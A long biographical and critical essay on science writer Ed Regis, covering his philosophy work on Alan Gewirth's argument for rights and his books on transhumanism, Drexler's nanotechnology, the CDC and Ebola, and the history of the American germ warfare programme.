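# Ed Regis: From Academic Philosophy to Science Journalism

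## From philosophy professor to full-time writer

Ed Regis is an American science writer who began as a philosophy professor. Born Edward Regis Jr. in New York City on January 7, 1944, he taught for sixteen years, wrote for philosophy journals and edited a book on an ambitious moral theory of the late twentieth century. He then left teaching and began writing about scientists and engineers with very large plans. His subjects have included freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, machines that would assemble objects molecule by molecule, germ weapons, the redesign of living cells and voyages to other stars. His first popular book was *Who Got Einstein's Office?* (1987) and his latest is *Starbound* (2025).

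Readers who follow debates about future technology may know him as an early chronicler of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Others know him as a harsh critic who by 2015 was attacking "pathological technologies", his term for huge projects whose appeal blinds their backers to risk and cost. Scientific American's author page, *Ed Regis*, lists an excerpt titled "Interstellar Travel as Delusional Fantasy", a much harsher tone than that of his first books on such subjects. According to the same page, he has written ten science books and flown 1,000 hours as a private pilot.

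Regis's academic career was conventional for a long time. He earned a BA at Hunter College in 1965, then an MA (1969) and a PhD in philosophy (1972) at New York University. According to the biographical entry *Regis, Edward, Jr. 1944-*, he began teaching a year before he finished the doctorate, as an assistant professor at Salisbury State College in Maryland. He taught at Howard University in Washington from 1972 to 1987, becoming an associate professor in 1976. From 1988 he was College Scholar at Western Maryland College in Westminster. University of Chicago Press' author page, *Edward Regis*, still describes him as an associate professor at Howard, while Macmillan's, *Ed Regis*, describes him as a full-time science writer.

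### Gewirth's argument for rights

As a philosopher, Regis worked on ethics. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, made him a fellow in 1980 and again in 1982, and the Earhart Foundation gave him a grant for 1980–81 to work on ethical theory. Much of his published work from these years concerns Alan Gewirth (1912–2004), a philosopher at the University of Chicago. Gewirth was an ethical rationalist, meaning he thought reason alone could prove basic moral principles. He published what he believed was a proof in *Reason and Morality* (1978).

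It was an odd thing to attempt at the time, because emotivism had dominated English-speaking moral philosophy for decades. On that view, "stealing is wrong" expresses the speaker's attitude to stealing and is neither true nor false, so it cannot be proved. An older obstacle was Hume's Law, the principle that facts about how things are cannot, by logic alone, yield a conclusion about how they ought to be. *Resurrecting Rights*, a warm review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, opened by calling Gewirth's book "decidedly unfashionable".

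Gewirth's way round Hume was to avoid starting from facts about what people need. He started from the point of view of someone who is acting, and asked what that person cannot deny without contradicting herself. He called this the dialectically necessary method. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* breaks the argument into five claims, each of which the agent must accept once she has accepted the one before:

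1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other persons should not interfere with my having them.
4. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

The first claim rests on an analysis of action. Anyone who acts has a purpose and thinks it worth achieving by some standard, though not necessarily a moral or even prudent one. A burglar, for example, thinks the burglary worth doing. Anyone who acts must also do so by her own unforced choice, since otherwise the purpose would be somebody else's. So whatever her purpose, she needs control over her own behaviour, which is what Gewirth meant by freedom, and the abilities and resources that give her some chance of success, which he called well-being. He ranked the parts of well-being by how urgently action depends on them. Life, health, food and shelter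 are basic. Next come the conditions that keep her capacity to act from shrinking, such as safety from theft, slander and broken promises. Last come the things that enlarge that capacity, such as education, income and self-esteem.

The argument depends mostly on the step from the second claim to the fourth, which Gewirth defended by contradiction. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a handout for an ethics course, explains the reasoning. If the agent denies that other people ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone, she must grant that they may interfere, and therefore that it is permissible for her to lack freedom and well-being. But she has already accepted that she must have them. She cannot hold both, so she has to withdraw the denial and claim a right.

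At this stage the right is only what Gewirth called prudential, because the agent claims it for her own sake without considering anyone else. The fifth claim introduces morality. She claimed the right simply because she is an agent with purposes to fulfil. If that is a sufficient reason in her case, it is sufficient in every case, so to be consistent, she must grant the same right to all other agents. From this, Gewirth derived his supreme moral principle, the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires each agent to respect the freedom and well-being of the people her actions affect as well as her own. She must also help those who cannot secure these goods by their own efforts, provided she sacrifices nothing comparable by helping.

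Even if every step of Gewirth's argument holds, it proves only that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights, not that they actually have them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Gewirth thought the difference did not matter in practice, because a person ought to do whatever she is rationally justified in thinking she ought to do, and no belief is better justified than one she cannot consistently give up.

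### Where the critics pushed

The main difficulty is the word "must". A diver must have air in the sense that she cannot keep diving without it, but this implies nothing about anyone else's duties. If the second claim uses "must" only in this sense, the third does not follow from it. Some commentators have accused Gewirth of moving in this way from a "must" of need to an "ought" of obligation. His defenders reply that the agent is committed to her purposes, unlike a doctor reporting on her needs. She therefore opposes anything that would take away the means to all of them, and this opposition is already a practical stance towards other people.

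That reply has some force, but it leaves a gap in the proof by contradiction. Someone who has no use for moral vocabulary can refuse both "they ought to leave me alone" and "they may interfere". He will fight off interference and resent it without calling it wrong or permitted. Gewirth has to show that such a person is confused, which is not obvious.

Critics also attacked the last step. Suppose an agent says that he has rights because of his superior intelligence, and that agents of ordinary intelligence therefore have none. Gewirth answered that without his superior intelligence the man would still be an agent and would still have to claim the same rights, so intelligence cannot have been his real ground. Critics doubted that this shows an outright contradiction in the man's position. Much later, *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*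 (2019) gave the step some support by translating the argument into formal logic and verifying by computer Gewirth's claim that the move from "I" to all agents needs no additional moral principle. The verification holds only if "necessary" means what the philosopher David Kaplan called indexical validity. Roughly, a sentence is indexically valid if it is true whoever utters it and whenever, as "I am here now" is. That sense suits an argument that each agent is supposed to make for herself. The verification does not resolve the diver's difficulty, which arises two steps earlier.

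Regis joined the dispute in December 1981 with "Gewirth on Rights", a nine-page paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*. A footnote in *Why Do We Have the Rights We Do?* (1984), an essay on the foundations of rights, lists it among a handful of criticisms of Gewirth to see "especially". The footnote does not distinguish between the critics' objections. E. M. Adams, also on the list, held that Gewirth had never analysed "necessary good" and "right" in a way that showed that the first entails the second.

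Regis then collected Gewirth's critics in one volume, *Gewirth's Ethical Rationalism*, which the University of Chicago Press published in 1984. It has an introduction by Regis, twelve new essays and a long closing reply by Gewirth. R. M. Hare, the best-known moral philosopher of the group, raised the question about the man with no moral vocabulary in "Do Agents Have to be Moralists?" W. D. Hudson wrote on the derivation of "ought" from "is", and Jesse Kalin on the persistence of egoism. James Hill discussed "marginal agents", a natural worry for any theory that bases rights on the capacity to act, since some human beings have little of it.

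A good part of the book is about politics. Gewirth thought his principle justified public support for people in need as well as protection from violence. Libertarians generally accept the protection but object to the support. Regis, a two-time fellow of the libertarian Reason Foundation, was familiar with this debate and included several libertarians: Jan Narveson wrote on negative and positive rights, Eric Mack on the duty to rescue, and Douglas Den Uyl and Tibor Machan on what Gewirth called the supportive state. He also included "Against Ethical Rationalism" by Kai Nielsen, a philosopher of the left.

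Gewirth's "Replies to My Critics" fills pages 192 to 255, about a quarter of the book, going by the reference list in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*. According to the publisher's description, he answers every contributor. His usual answer to the charge that his argument assumes morality too early appears in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, a reply to a different set of critics. He says there that a judgment is moral only when the person making it is concerned to uphold other people's interests as well as his own. The agent's first claim fails that test, so morality enters only when the agent has to admit that every other prospective agent has the rights he claims for himself. This answers the charge, but it is less help against a critic who doubts that the agent needs to claim a *right* of any kind, prudential or otherwise.

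The argument never won general acceptance. Beyleveld defended it in a book, *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), and attributed the resistance to misunderstanding of Gewirth's method. White writes in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* that Gewirth's work attracted much attention between 1978 and 2000 but very little afterwards, and by then Regis had long since moved on.

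### Aliens, magazines and Einstein's office

Regis began moving towards science while still working in philosophy. In 1982 he won an annual Philosophy Club symposium prize for an essay on the morality of sending many generations of people to the stars. Three years later Cambridge University Press published his second edited volume, *Extraterrestrials: Science and Alien Intelligence*. Like the Gewirth book, it brought together experts to argue over one large question, but this time they included scientists as well as philosophers. Regis wrote a chapter on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, argued that humans could understand intelligent aliens, because any creature that solves problems faces limits of space, time and materials that will lead it to ways of thinking humans would recognise.

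The subject suited Regis's training. With no aliens to examine, a writer on alien minds has to ask what follows from the bare idea of an intelligent being, much as Gewirth had asked what follows from the bare idea of an agent. The subject also interested readers far outside philosophy departments, and Regis was reaching them through magazines. He became a frequent contributor to *Omni*, a glossy monthly that ran science reporting next to science fiction. *Regis, Edward, Jr. 1944-* lists his other outlets, which include both academic journals (*The Thomist*, *The New Scholasticism* and *Teaching Philosophy*) and popular magazines (*Discover*, *Science Digest*, *Smithsonian* and *Air and Space*).

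Regis published *Who Got Einstein's Office? Eccentricity and Genius at the Institute for Advanced Study* in 1987, the year he left Howard. It was the first book he signed "Ed" instead of "Edward". Abraham Flexner, an expert on education, had the idea for the Institute, in Princeton, New Jersey, and wanted it to be a place where scholars could pursue pure theory in ideal conditions. Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld, who had made a fortune in department stores, funded it. Regis first tells the Institute's history, then describes its people and their theories, from Albert Einstein, famous for his quirks, to the brilliant and flamboyant Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann.

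The office went to Arne Beurling, a Swedish mathematician. Few readers of a popular science book would have known the name, which makes the title something of a tease, but the approach is fairly typical of Regis. He draws readers in with gossip about a room, then uses the people who passed through it to introduce the mathematics and physics they did there. He then has to explain the theory well enough to make it worth the reader's effort.

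Reviewers mostly praised the book. Jonathan Weiner, in the *New York Times Book Review*, found it "entertaining" and ranked its introductions to scientific theories "among the best I have read". In the *Los Angeles Times Book Review*, Malcolm MacPherson called Regis a "science writer of the first magnitude". Robert Kanigel of the *Washington Post* was more guarded. He thought Regis a competent science writer and expected readers with some science to race through the book, but he suspected him of "manipulating his material" and "reaching for effect". This complaint concerns Regis's method more than any particular passage. A writer who relies on eccentric characters to keep readers interested in physics has a reason to exaggerate their eccentricity, and many people at the Institute had ordinary working routines.

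No account by Regis of why he gave up teaching has been found. The dates suggest that he changed careers gradually. He was winning prizes for essays on starflight while still writing about Gewirth, and he must have been well into the Einstein book during his last years at Howard. He was then affiliated with Western Maryland College, but not as a professor. Hachette Book Group's *Edward Regis*, an author note from this period, places him there and describes him as already working on a book about "extremely advanced science and technology", which appeared in 1990 as *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*.

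## Books on transhumanists, Extropians and nanotechnology

*Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990) grew partly out of a talk that made Regis furious. An episode of Carl Sagan's television series *Cosmos* about a four-hundred-year voyage had first interested him in the ethics of starflight, and he took a paper on the subject to a conference at Los Alamos National Laboratory. There he heard David Criswell propose taking the Sun apart. Regis told *Cryonics* (1990), the magazine of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, that he had thought it the stupidest idea he had ever heard and could not see why taxpayers should support it. He then read Criswell's paper, found the plan increasingly plausible as he learned more, and sold an article about it to *Omni*.

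Regis chose the schemes for the book in much the same spirit. Each had to sound impossible at first but break no known law of nature. He defined anyone whose idea did break one as a crackpot and left such people out. His example was the perpetual motion machine, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The test is easy to pass, because a plan can be consistent with physics even if nobody knows how to carry it out, and this caused most of the later trouble over his books on the future.

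Regis's original proposal did not include cryonics, the freezing of people after legal death in the hope of reviving them. He got the idea of adding it by chance in January 1988, when Bob Truax, the engineer who designed the rocket in which Evel Knievel tried to jump the Snake River Canyon, remarked in an interview that he would like to have his head frozen one day. At about the same time, police took Alcor's Mike Darwin in for questioning about the severed head of Dora Kent, whose son had asked Alcor to preserve it. The coroner suspected murder. Regis used the case to tie the book together.

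### Chickens, uploads and living programs

Charles Oliver wrote in *Weird Science*, his review for Reason, that people will reach the transhuman condition when they "have gone everywhere, done all things, and so on." Steve Bridge, a cryonicist, defined a transhuman more exactly as someone who wants to escape the human limits of one body, one planet, a short life and a brain of limited power. Henson (1992) reposted his review online in *Cryonics background material available*. Bridge thought Regis was the first outsider to see that the people freezing heads, planning space colonies and designing robot bodies formed a single subculture.

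Regis called his subjects' motive "fin-de-siècle hubristic mania". A blog review, *Great Mambo Chicken & The Transhuman Condition by Ed Regis* (2012), explains this as a desire for perfect knowledge and total control. To the Greeks, hubris meant ruinous pride, but Bridge suspected that Regis meant the term as a sort of compliment.

The chickens of the title are the tamest example, because the experiment really happened. Storey's *The Great Mambo Chicken* reproduces a long passage about it that evidently comes from the book. Arthur Hamilton Smith, known as Milt, worked at the University of California at Davis and wanted to know how people would fare in stronger gravity. He picked chickens because, like people, they walk upright on two legs and have two limbs that bear no weight. He and his assistants put hundreds of them in two eighteen-foot centrifuges and spun them day and night at two and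 a half times normal gravity, usually for three to six months or more. Over 23 generations, the birds consistently lost fat, pumped more blood, and tripled their capacity for work, as measured by wing-beating and treadmill tests.

*Regis, Edward, Jr. 1944-* gives the experimenter's name as "Arthur Hamilton Milt", turning his nickname into a surname. He signed *Principles of Gravitational Biology* as Arthur H. Smith. The entry also dates the work to the early 1970s, but Smith and Kelly had already discussed such research in relation to long stays in space in *Biological Effects of Chronic Acceleration* (1965). In centrifuge experiments on bird eggs, up to twice normal gravity did embryos little harm, while four times normal gravity killed 91% of them. The adult birds grew stronger under load, as people do when they lift weights, so they are weak evidence for anything more exotic.

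Hans Moravec, who headed the robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to leave the body behind. He thought a computer could someday hold everything in a brain, including its memories, beliefs and feelings. His book *Mind Children* (1988) describes the transfer as a thought experiment. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, measures the activity in a thin layer of brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the layer and the program. When she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the program does all her thinking. She could then live in a "bush robot", whose arms branch into finer and finer fingers. According to Publishers Weekly, Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* also mentions a plan to beam human minds to distant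 galaxies.

The slowness of the operation matters because if the surgeon copied the whole brain at once, the patient would still be lying on the table beside her copy, and it would be hard to say that she had gone anywhere. When he replaces the layers one by one, there is no obvious moment at which she stops existing. But she might still die gradually, and pressing the button can't show whether she has, since a perfect imitation of her would also report no difference.

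Regis told *Cryonics* that he could believe in everything in the book except travel into the past, which he thought was metaphysically impossible even if physics allowed it. But he wanted very little of it for himself. Asked whether he was a transhuman, he called himself "a rather conventional, conservative guy" who did not want to become a computer program, a bush robot or a visitor to Mars. He did want to live longer, but he said the paperwork had kept him from signing up for cryonics.

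The book's strangest claim about computers came from artificial life researchers, several of whom maintained at a 1987 conference in Los Alamos that some of their programs were, in an important sense, alive. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, quotes the book on one of them, Dave Jefferson, who had written programs containing foxes, rabbits and grass. Jefferson proposed defining life as any system that is open to energy, adapts to its environment and produces varied copies of itself. He said some programs would fit this definition or any other reasonable one. In his view, it was the population that was alive, since it grew, adapted, reproduced and evolved, rather than any single artificial rabbit.

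Steve Talbott, a contributing editor of the journal, objected that such researchers work out relationships in program logic, imagine physical creatures that obey them, and then present those creatures as proof of how real organisms evolve. This is a good objection to treating the programs as evidence about biology, because such evidence has to come from observing the world. It is weaker against Jefferson's narrower point about definitions. The weakest part of that point is the phrase "open to energy", since a computer draws real power but an artificial rabbit, like the whole population, eats only simulated grass.

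Regis gives Jefferson's reasoning in his own voice. If programs can replicate, mutate, interact with an environment and learn, he asks, "then why couldn't they be considered in some sense alive?" It is hard to tell whether he is asking the question himself or reporting it, and he writes this way often enough that reviewers read the book differently. The ambiguity did not trouble Howard Rheingold, who wrote in *Great Mambo Chicken & The Transhuman Condition* that Regis was like an anthropologist on an expedition, "often funny but never condescending", who let the grandiosity of the ideas show without making fun of anyone. The reviewer for The New Atlantis admired the writing but found only "a few pages here and there" of serious criticism. In the online discussion that Henson joined, one reader recommended the cryonics section as a sceptical account, while Alcor's own reviewers praised it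 as accurate and fair.

Oliver's complaint in Reason is the most useful because it isn't about tone. He compared the visionaries to medieval theologians discussing angels on the head of a pin. The visionaries talked endlessly about what tiny cell-repairing robots could do but said almost nothing about where the robots would come from, which Regis's entrance test had never required them to explain.

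### *Wired* and the Extropians

In 1994 Regis reported for *Wired* on the Extropians, the mainly Californian transhumanist movement led by Max More. More later defined extropy, in *The Extropian Principles* (1998), as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The movement was tiny. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the first issue of its magazine, in 1988, ran to 50 copies. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, counted about 360 paid-up members, who had their own handshake and hoped to hold a party one day at the far edge of the universe. (*Cryonics* had asked Regis in 1990 whether he would attend. Probably not, he said, because he did not like bean dip.)

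Later writers used Regis's article as a source on the movement's early days. *The Politics of Transhumanism* cites it for More's explanation that he gave up the surname O'Connor to remind himself "always to improve, never to be static".

It is less clear how far Regis himself belonged to the Extropians. According to *Regis, Edward, Jr. 1944-*, he "is a member of the Extropians". The entry also quotes a *Wired* article in which he wrote that nobody could any longer dismiss any ambition or fantasy as crazy, because technology now let people manipulate themselves as well as the outside world. That sounds like his own belief, but he may only have been passing on his subjects' mood, since he narrates their thoughts so freely. In Nanotechnology Now's *Ed Regis Interview December 2001* (2001), he said that he "used to be a big fan of Extropianism", which does not show that he was ever a member.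 Since he was no longer even a fan by then, the entry's present tense was out of date when its editors last revised it, in 2004 or later.

One of the two reasons Regis gave for his waning enthusiasm was that the philosophy makes people dissatisfied with what they already have. "Always seeking more is a kind of curse," he said. More's surname was meant to express nearly the opposite. Regis had told *Cryonics* eleven years earlier that he was more or less satisfied with his body and his farm, so this may have been an old feeling that eventually outweighed his enthusiasm.

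His other reason was that Extropians wanted an ideal language, whose name he had forgotten, in which certain things would be impossible to say. He called this a form of thought control. McClellan describes something milder, a fondness for cheerful new terms such as "de-animation" for death. Such words may encourage people to avoid a thought but do not prevent them from having it.

In February 1997 *Wired* published "The Doomslayer", Regis's profile of Julian Simon, an economist who argued that human ingenuity makes resources more plentiful over time. The article opens with a list of familiar environmental fears, which Regis calls "The Litany", and then declares every item false. Its centerpiece is Simon's 1980 bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would fall over ten years. They did, and Simon collected $576.07.

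Karpf, in *The Two Bets*, calls the profile hagiography. He notes that metal prices were unusually high in 1980, and that economists who later tested every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 found that Ehrlich's side would have won in 63% of them. Regis could not have known that figure in 1997, but he could have mentioned the 1980 price spike. Karpf's more damaging objection is that air and water got cleaner in those decades, and Regis never considers whether environmental regulation was the cause. If it was, some of the people Regis mocked were wrong partly because their warnings were heeded.

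### Drexler's assemblers

Regis devoted *Nano* (1995) to one idea from *Great Mambo Chicken*, molecular nanotechnology. *Nano* tells the story of the idea through the career of Eric Drexler, who conceived it as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s.

Drexler's basic machine is the assembler, a few hundred atoms across, with a computer and a robot arm. The arm presses a reactive molecule against the object under construction, in exactly the right place for a chemical bond to form, then fetches the next one. A single assembler would take far too long to make anything visible, so it would begin by copying itself. If every assembler took two hours to build another, one would become 4,096 in a day. Regis describes factories on this scale, with conveyor belts, vacuum pumps and ball bearings made of molecules. Such a factory could turn grass clippings into beef. Assemblers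 might also repair the cells of frozen people, which is why cryonicists were so interested in them. The corresponding fear is "grey goo", in which runaway assemblers turn the whole Earth into copies of themselves.

Chemists doubted that Drexler's nanotechnology could work. *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990) collected their objections five years before *Nano* appeared. Robert Silbey, a chemist at MIT, said that Drexler treated molecules as rigid machine parts, when they vibrate and bend. A lone atom sticks to almost anything, so an assembler's arm could easily pick one up but might not have the energy to release it. Groups of atoms are easier to handle, but each protein that carries them bonds with only one or two kinds, and a universal gripper would have to hold every kind. To see individual atoms, an assembler would need X-rays, whose wavelengths are as short as an atom, and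 it would break apart before it could produce them.

Drexler replied that assemblers would not usually handle single atoms. They would guide reactive groups into position, and each reaction would add one or several atoms. That deals with much of the stickiness problem but doesn't explain how a universal gripper would work. He also said that chemists think about what they can study today, while engineers think about what people could build in the future. That may be true, but it doesn't supply the missing chemistry. The best evidence on his side is the living cell, whose many molecular machines show that such machinery is possible. But nearly all of them do a single job, and they rely on random motion to bring the right molecules together. Years later, *Nanocosm*, a review in Physics Today, still took it for granted that Drexler's machines were infeasible.

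Reviewers of *Nano* mostly agreed that Regis had taken Drexler's side but differed on how much it mattered. The Oxford chemist Peter Atkins, writing in Times Higher Education's *Drexler* (1995), thought it ruined the book. He called the book an "uncritical hagiography" that relied on "cavalier chemistry" and left every difficulty for chemists to sort out later. Robert J. Crawford complained in *Technology Review* that Regis dismissed critics by accusing them of resisting a new paradigm that he never defined. Hyde, in *Under The Microscope*, credited Regis with reporting the critics' views but said he often presented them only as straw men.

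Other reviewers were more forgiving. Kirkus Reviews' *NANO* said that Regis "all but canonizes Drexler" but called the book clear and readable. In *Review:Nano*, Lampe, a believer in nanotechnology, thought it biased but gave it eight out of ten, noting that Regis had at least compared Drexler's followers to a cult. Fifteen years later, The New Atlantis called it "still the only good narrative history" of how the idea began. The book can be a good history even if Regis, after years of following Drexler, got the chemistry wrong.

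Atkins understood the book to put Drexler's world perhaps as little as fifteen years away. If Atkins was right, the book gave a shorter timeline than Regis had in 1990, when he told *Cryonics* that forecasts of ten and thirty years were both "wildly optimistic" and that he expected nothing of the kind within fifty.

### Why prepare for it?

By 2001 Regis was no longer excited about nanotechnology. When Nanotechnology Now asked how society should prepare for mature molecular nanotechnology, he answered, "You've got to be joking." In about fifteen years he had seen conferences, institutes, workshops, newsletters and simulations, but no substantial progress towards the technology itself. He advised the public to forget about nanotechnology scenarios, good or bad. Sauve, in *Nano, Ed Regis*, had read the 1995 book as a long pamphlet on why people should be prepared.

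Regis argues from the fact that nobody knows when or whether a breakthrough will come. It might happen tomorrow, he said, or in a hundred years. That is a fair criticism of anyone with a timetable, but it does not favour waiting, because if the machines might arrive tomorrow, a person who has made no plans is taking a risk too.

He then argued from experience that people could wait for nanotechnology and adjust to it afterwards, as they had adjusted without trouble to the moon landing, the Concorde, video recorders, heart transplants, cloned sheep and "truly stylish Japanese sports cars". Julian Simon would probably have approved, since he too trusted people to solve problems as they arose. But nothing on Regis's list makes copies of itself, and when one of these inventions fails, it harms a limited number of people and everyone else can learn from the failure.

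Finally, he said, the worrying and planning are wasted if the revolution never comes or comes at some other time. The same is true of fire insurance. Preparing is worthwhile when the chance of the disaster, multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent, is greater than the cost of preparing, even if the disaster never happens.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the obvious reply that people cannot adapt to or learn from a disaster that destroys them, so they cannot rely on the usual method of waiting to see what goes wrong. His *Existential Risks* (2002) named nanotechnology among the developments that could decide whether humanity has a future. Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), published in Regis's own magazine, had already listed it among the technologies that might make humans an endangered species.

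Self-copying machines would also leave little time to respond. The founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology told Cascio (2006), in *Revolution in a Box*, that the owner of one molecular factory could have thousands more within a day, and that they most feared an arms race. They were "not willing to leave the outcome to chance" and had recruited more than 60 experts to study the problem, so their group would presumably have belonged on Regis's list of study groups.

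He would have had a point. Multiplying a huge loss by a tiny probability can justify almost any amount of worry, so the probability needs evidence. Fifteen years of very little progress is evidence that the danger was not close. It is also hard to design safeguards for a machine when nobody knows how it would work. These are good reasons to spend little on preparation in 2001, but they do not show that people could safely wait until assemblers existed, and neither does his list of inventions. He had come round to the view of his harshest reviewer, Atkins, who had ended his 1995 attack on *Nano* by saying that nobody yet needed to worry about grey goo.

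Regis next wrote about technology that people were already selling. *The Info Mesa* (2003) profiles scientists around Santa Fe, New Mexico, including Dave Weininger and Stuart Kauffman, whose software companies used simulation and complexity theory to help businesses track cargo and researchers look for new medicines. While writing it, he told Nanotechnology Now that three of the four firms he was studying were based on technology that one very bright person had created, and that talk of everyone working together reminded him of Soviet five-year plans. Steven Levy of *Newsweek* thought Regis could "spin a good yarn" and explain difficult science.

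## Books on disease, germ warfare and genetic engineering

Between *Nano* and *The Info Mesa*, Regis wrote two books about microbes. The first, *Virus Ground Zero* (1996), argues that Americans had come to fear new viruses too much, and partly blames the agency that fights them, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

### Killer viruses and the CDC

Two popular books of 1994, Richard Preston's *The Hot Zone* and Laurie Garrett's *The Coming Plague*, had prepared the public for a catastrophe. In the 1995 film *Outbreak*, a deadly African virus reaches a small town in California. A couple of months after the film's release, Ebola broke out in the crowded city of Kikwit in Zaire.

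Regis follows the CDC team that went there. According to Reason's *Bug Zappers* (1997), a sympathetic review, the virus was spreading mainly through the city's general hospital. The doctors cleaned the floors, removed used needles and bodies, applied bleach to everything and introduced gloves and masks. About 300 people died in a city of half a million. Regis concluded that Ebola, Marburg and Lassa were "diseases of poverty and bad hospitals", which ordinary hygiene could stop.

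Regis dismissed Preston's idea that AIDS was "the revenge of the rain forest", comparing it to the old belief in gods who hurl thunderbolts. The New Republic's *The Hot Zone* had already called Preston's book "patient zero" in an epidemic of virus paranoia, and the science writer David Quammen also criticized the book harshly in Michigan Public's *How 'The Hot Zone' Got It Wrong And Other Tales Of Ebola's History* (2014). Preston evidently bore Regis no grudge, since the bookseller Powell's quotes him calling Regis's later book *What Is Life?* "a scrumptious gem".

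The criticism of the CDC has a mild and a severe version. Publishers Weekly's *Virus Ground Zero* stresses the mild one, that the agency had become so good at identifying unknown microbes that the world began to look more diseased, though many of the "new" diseases were only newly noticed. *Regis, Edward, Jr. 1944-* summarises the severe one, that the CDC exaggerated threats to increase its budget and importance. The mild version is easier to believe because it doesn't assume that the CDC acted in bad faith.

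Regis also called the CDC "the ultimate self-amplifying federal bureaucracy". It began in the 1940s as a small agency for getting rid of malaria, and by the late 1970s it was taking an interest in smoking, car accidents, stress and violence. By 1994 its centre for infectious diseases received only about 10% of the budget. Regis objected that people choose violence freely and don't catch it like an infection. He noted that American deaths from infectious disease rose between 1980 and 1992, while the agency was taking on too many other problems.

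These figures are weaker evidence than Regis wanted. The CDC may not have neglected infections, because a tenth of a large budget can be more than the whole of a small one. Much of the rise in deaths came from AIDS, a new disease, which is a problem for a book that plays down new diseases. If Regis wanted the public to worry about large dangers instead of exotic ones, he should have welcomed the CDC's interest in smoking, which was killing roughly 400,000 Americans a year. He has a better argument about liberty, which is that an agency may quarantine people to protect their neighbours but needs a different reason to stop them from harming themselves.

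Public health officials accused of raising false alarms can reply that "if we do our jobs right, nothing happens," as the epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers writes in a book discussed in The New Republic's *America’s Coming Public Health Crisis*. A foreign team brought bleach and body bags to Kikwit, so the 300 deaths there cannot show how many people Ebola would have killed without that team. But the same reply could excuse any false alarm, and Regis gave a good example of one. In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the public against a swine flu that had already disappeared. By his account, the side effects killed 58 people and the programme saved nobody.

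Ebola was also an easy case for him, since it spreads mostly through close contact and dirty needles. In *Killers Among Us*, a review of a more alarming book on viruses, Turner (1997) repeated the geneticist Joshua Lederberg's question of what would happen if a virus as lethal as Ebola incubated for as long as HIV and spread like a cold. Gloves and household bleach would do little to stop such a virus. Covid-19 later spread through the air worldwide, though it kills a far smaller share of the people it infects than Ebola does.

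Regis was too confident even about Ebola. The epidemic that began in West Africa in December 2013 killed more than 11,000 people and, according to Wilson's *Epidemic* (2020), "quickly overwhelmed the global health system". An American adviser to Sierra Leone, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ebola* (2014), called it "Global Health's Katrina moment", comparing it to the bungled response to the 2005 hurricane. Regis had been right about how to stop the virus, and the few cases that reached rich countries caused no large outbreaks. But the description "diseases of poverty and bad hospitals" is reassuring only to people who live near good hospitals.

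### Germ warfare and the Smithsonian

*The Biology of Doom* (1999) is a history of the American biological weapons programme. Regis worked from more than 2,000 pages of formerly secret documents and long interviews with retired scientists. He wanted to know what the scientists had done, and why nobody had used such weapons in a major war.

The encyclopedia entry on Regis puts the start of the American biological warfare programme in the 1930s, and Publishers Weekly's *The Biology of Doom* says the late 1930s. Both dates are too early. According to National Academies' *Committees on Biological Warfare* (2001), the Secretary of War first asked for a study of biological warfare in October 1941. The scientists reported in February 1942, and the government set up a civilian agency, the War Research Service, later that year. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* dates the formal weapons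 programme to 1943, when the Army opened its research centre at Camp Detrick, Maryland. The mistake may come from the German and British programmes, which did begin in the 1930s.

Regis found that after World War II, American officials gave Shiro Ishii, who had run Japan's experiments on prisoners, immunity from prosecution in return for his data. In the 1950s and 1960s, the government released supposedly harmless microbes over American cities without telling the residents. The Army also infected 2,200 Seventh-day Adventist servicemen who had volunteered. Naftali (2000), in *Death Factories*, thought the book refuted Soviet and Chinese claims that the United States had used germ weapons in Korea by showing that the country had no working capacity to use them until after that war.

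Regis argues that armies had not used biological weapons because they are "exceedingly poor weapons". He says they are slow and invisible, so they cannot shock an enemy into surrender as a bombardment can. Jonathan Tucker, an arms-control specialist, answered in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology) that a silent weapon might frighten people more, and that governments had held back partly out of moral disgust. Danchin (2000) pointed out that Japan did spread plague in China, as Regis himself reports, so at most Regis needs to explain why nobody else did.

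Regis rejected the moral explanation. He argued that dying of disease is no worse than dying of a bullet or radiation, and that one could even call germ weapons less objectionable because they are more "natural". This is a strange argument from someone who had spent years on Hume's Law, since the fact that plague occurs in nature does not make it any better for an army to kill people with it. The argument also does not address Tucker's point that such weapons kill civilians more readily than soldiers, which is a reason for disgust however little the victims suffer.

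President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, and an international treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972. Because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then cheated, Regis called Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history". Tucker found this much too harsh, since more countries would probably have sought the weapons if the United States had kept its own. The verdict also fits badly with the rest of the book, because the United States gave up very little if germ weapons are exceedingly poor.

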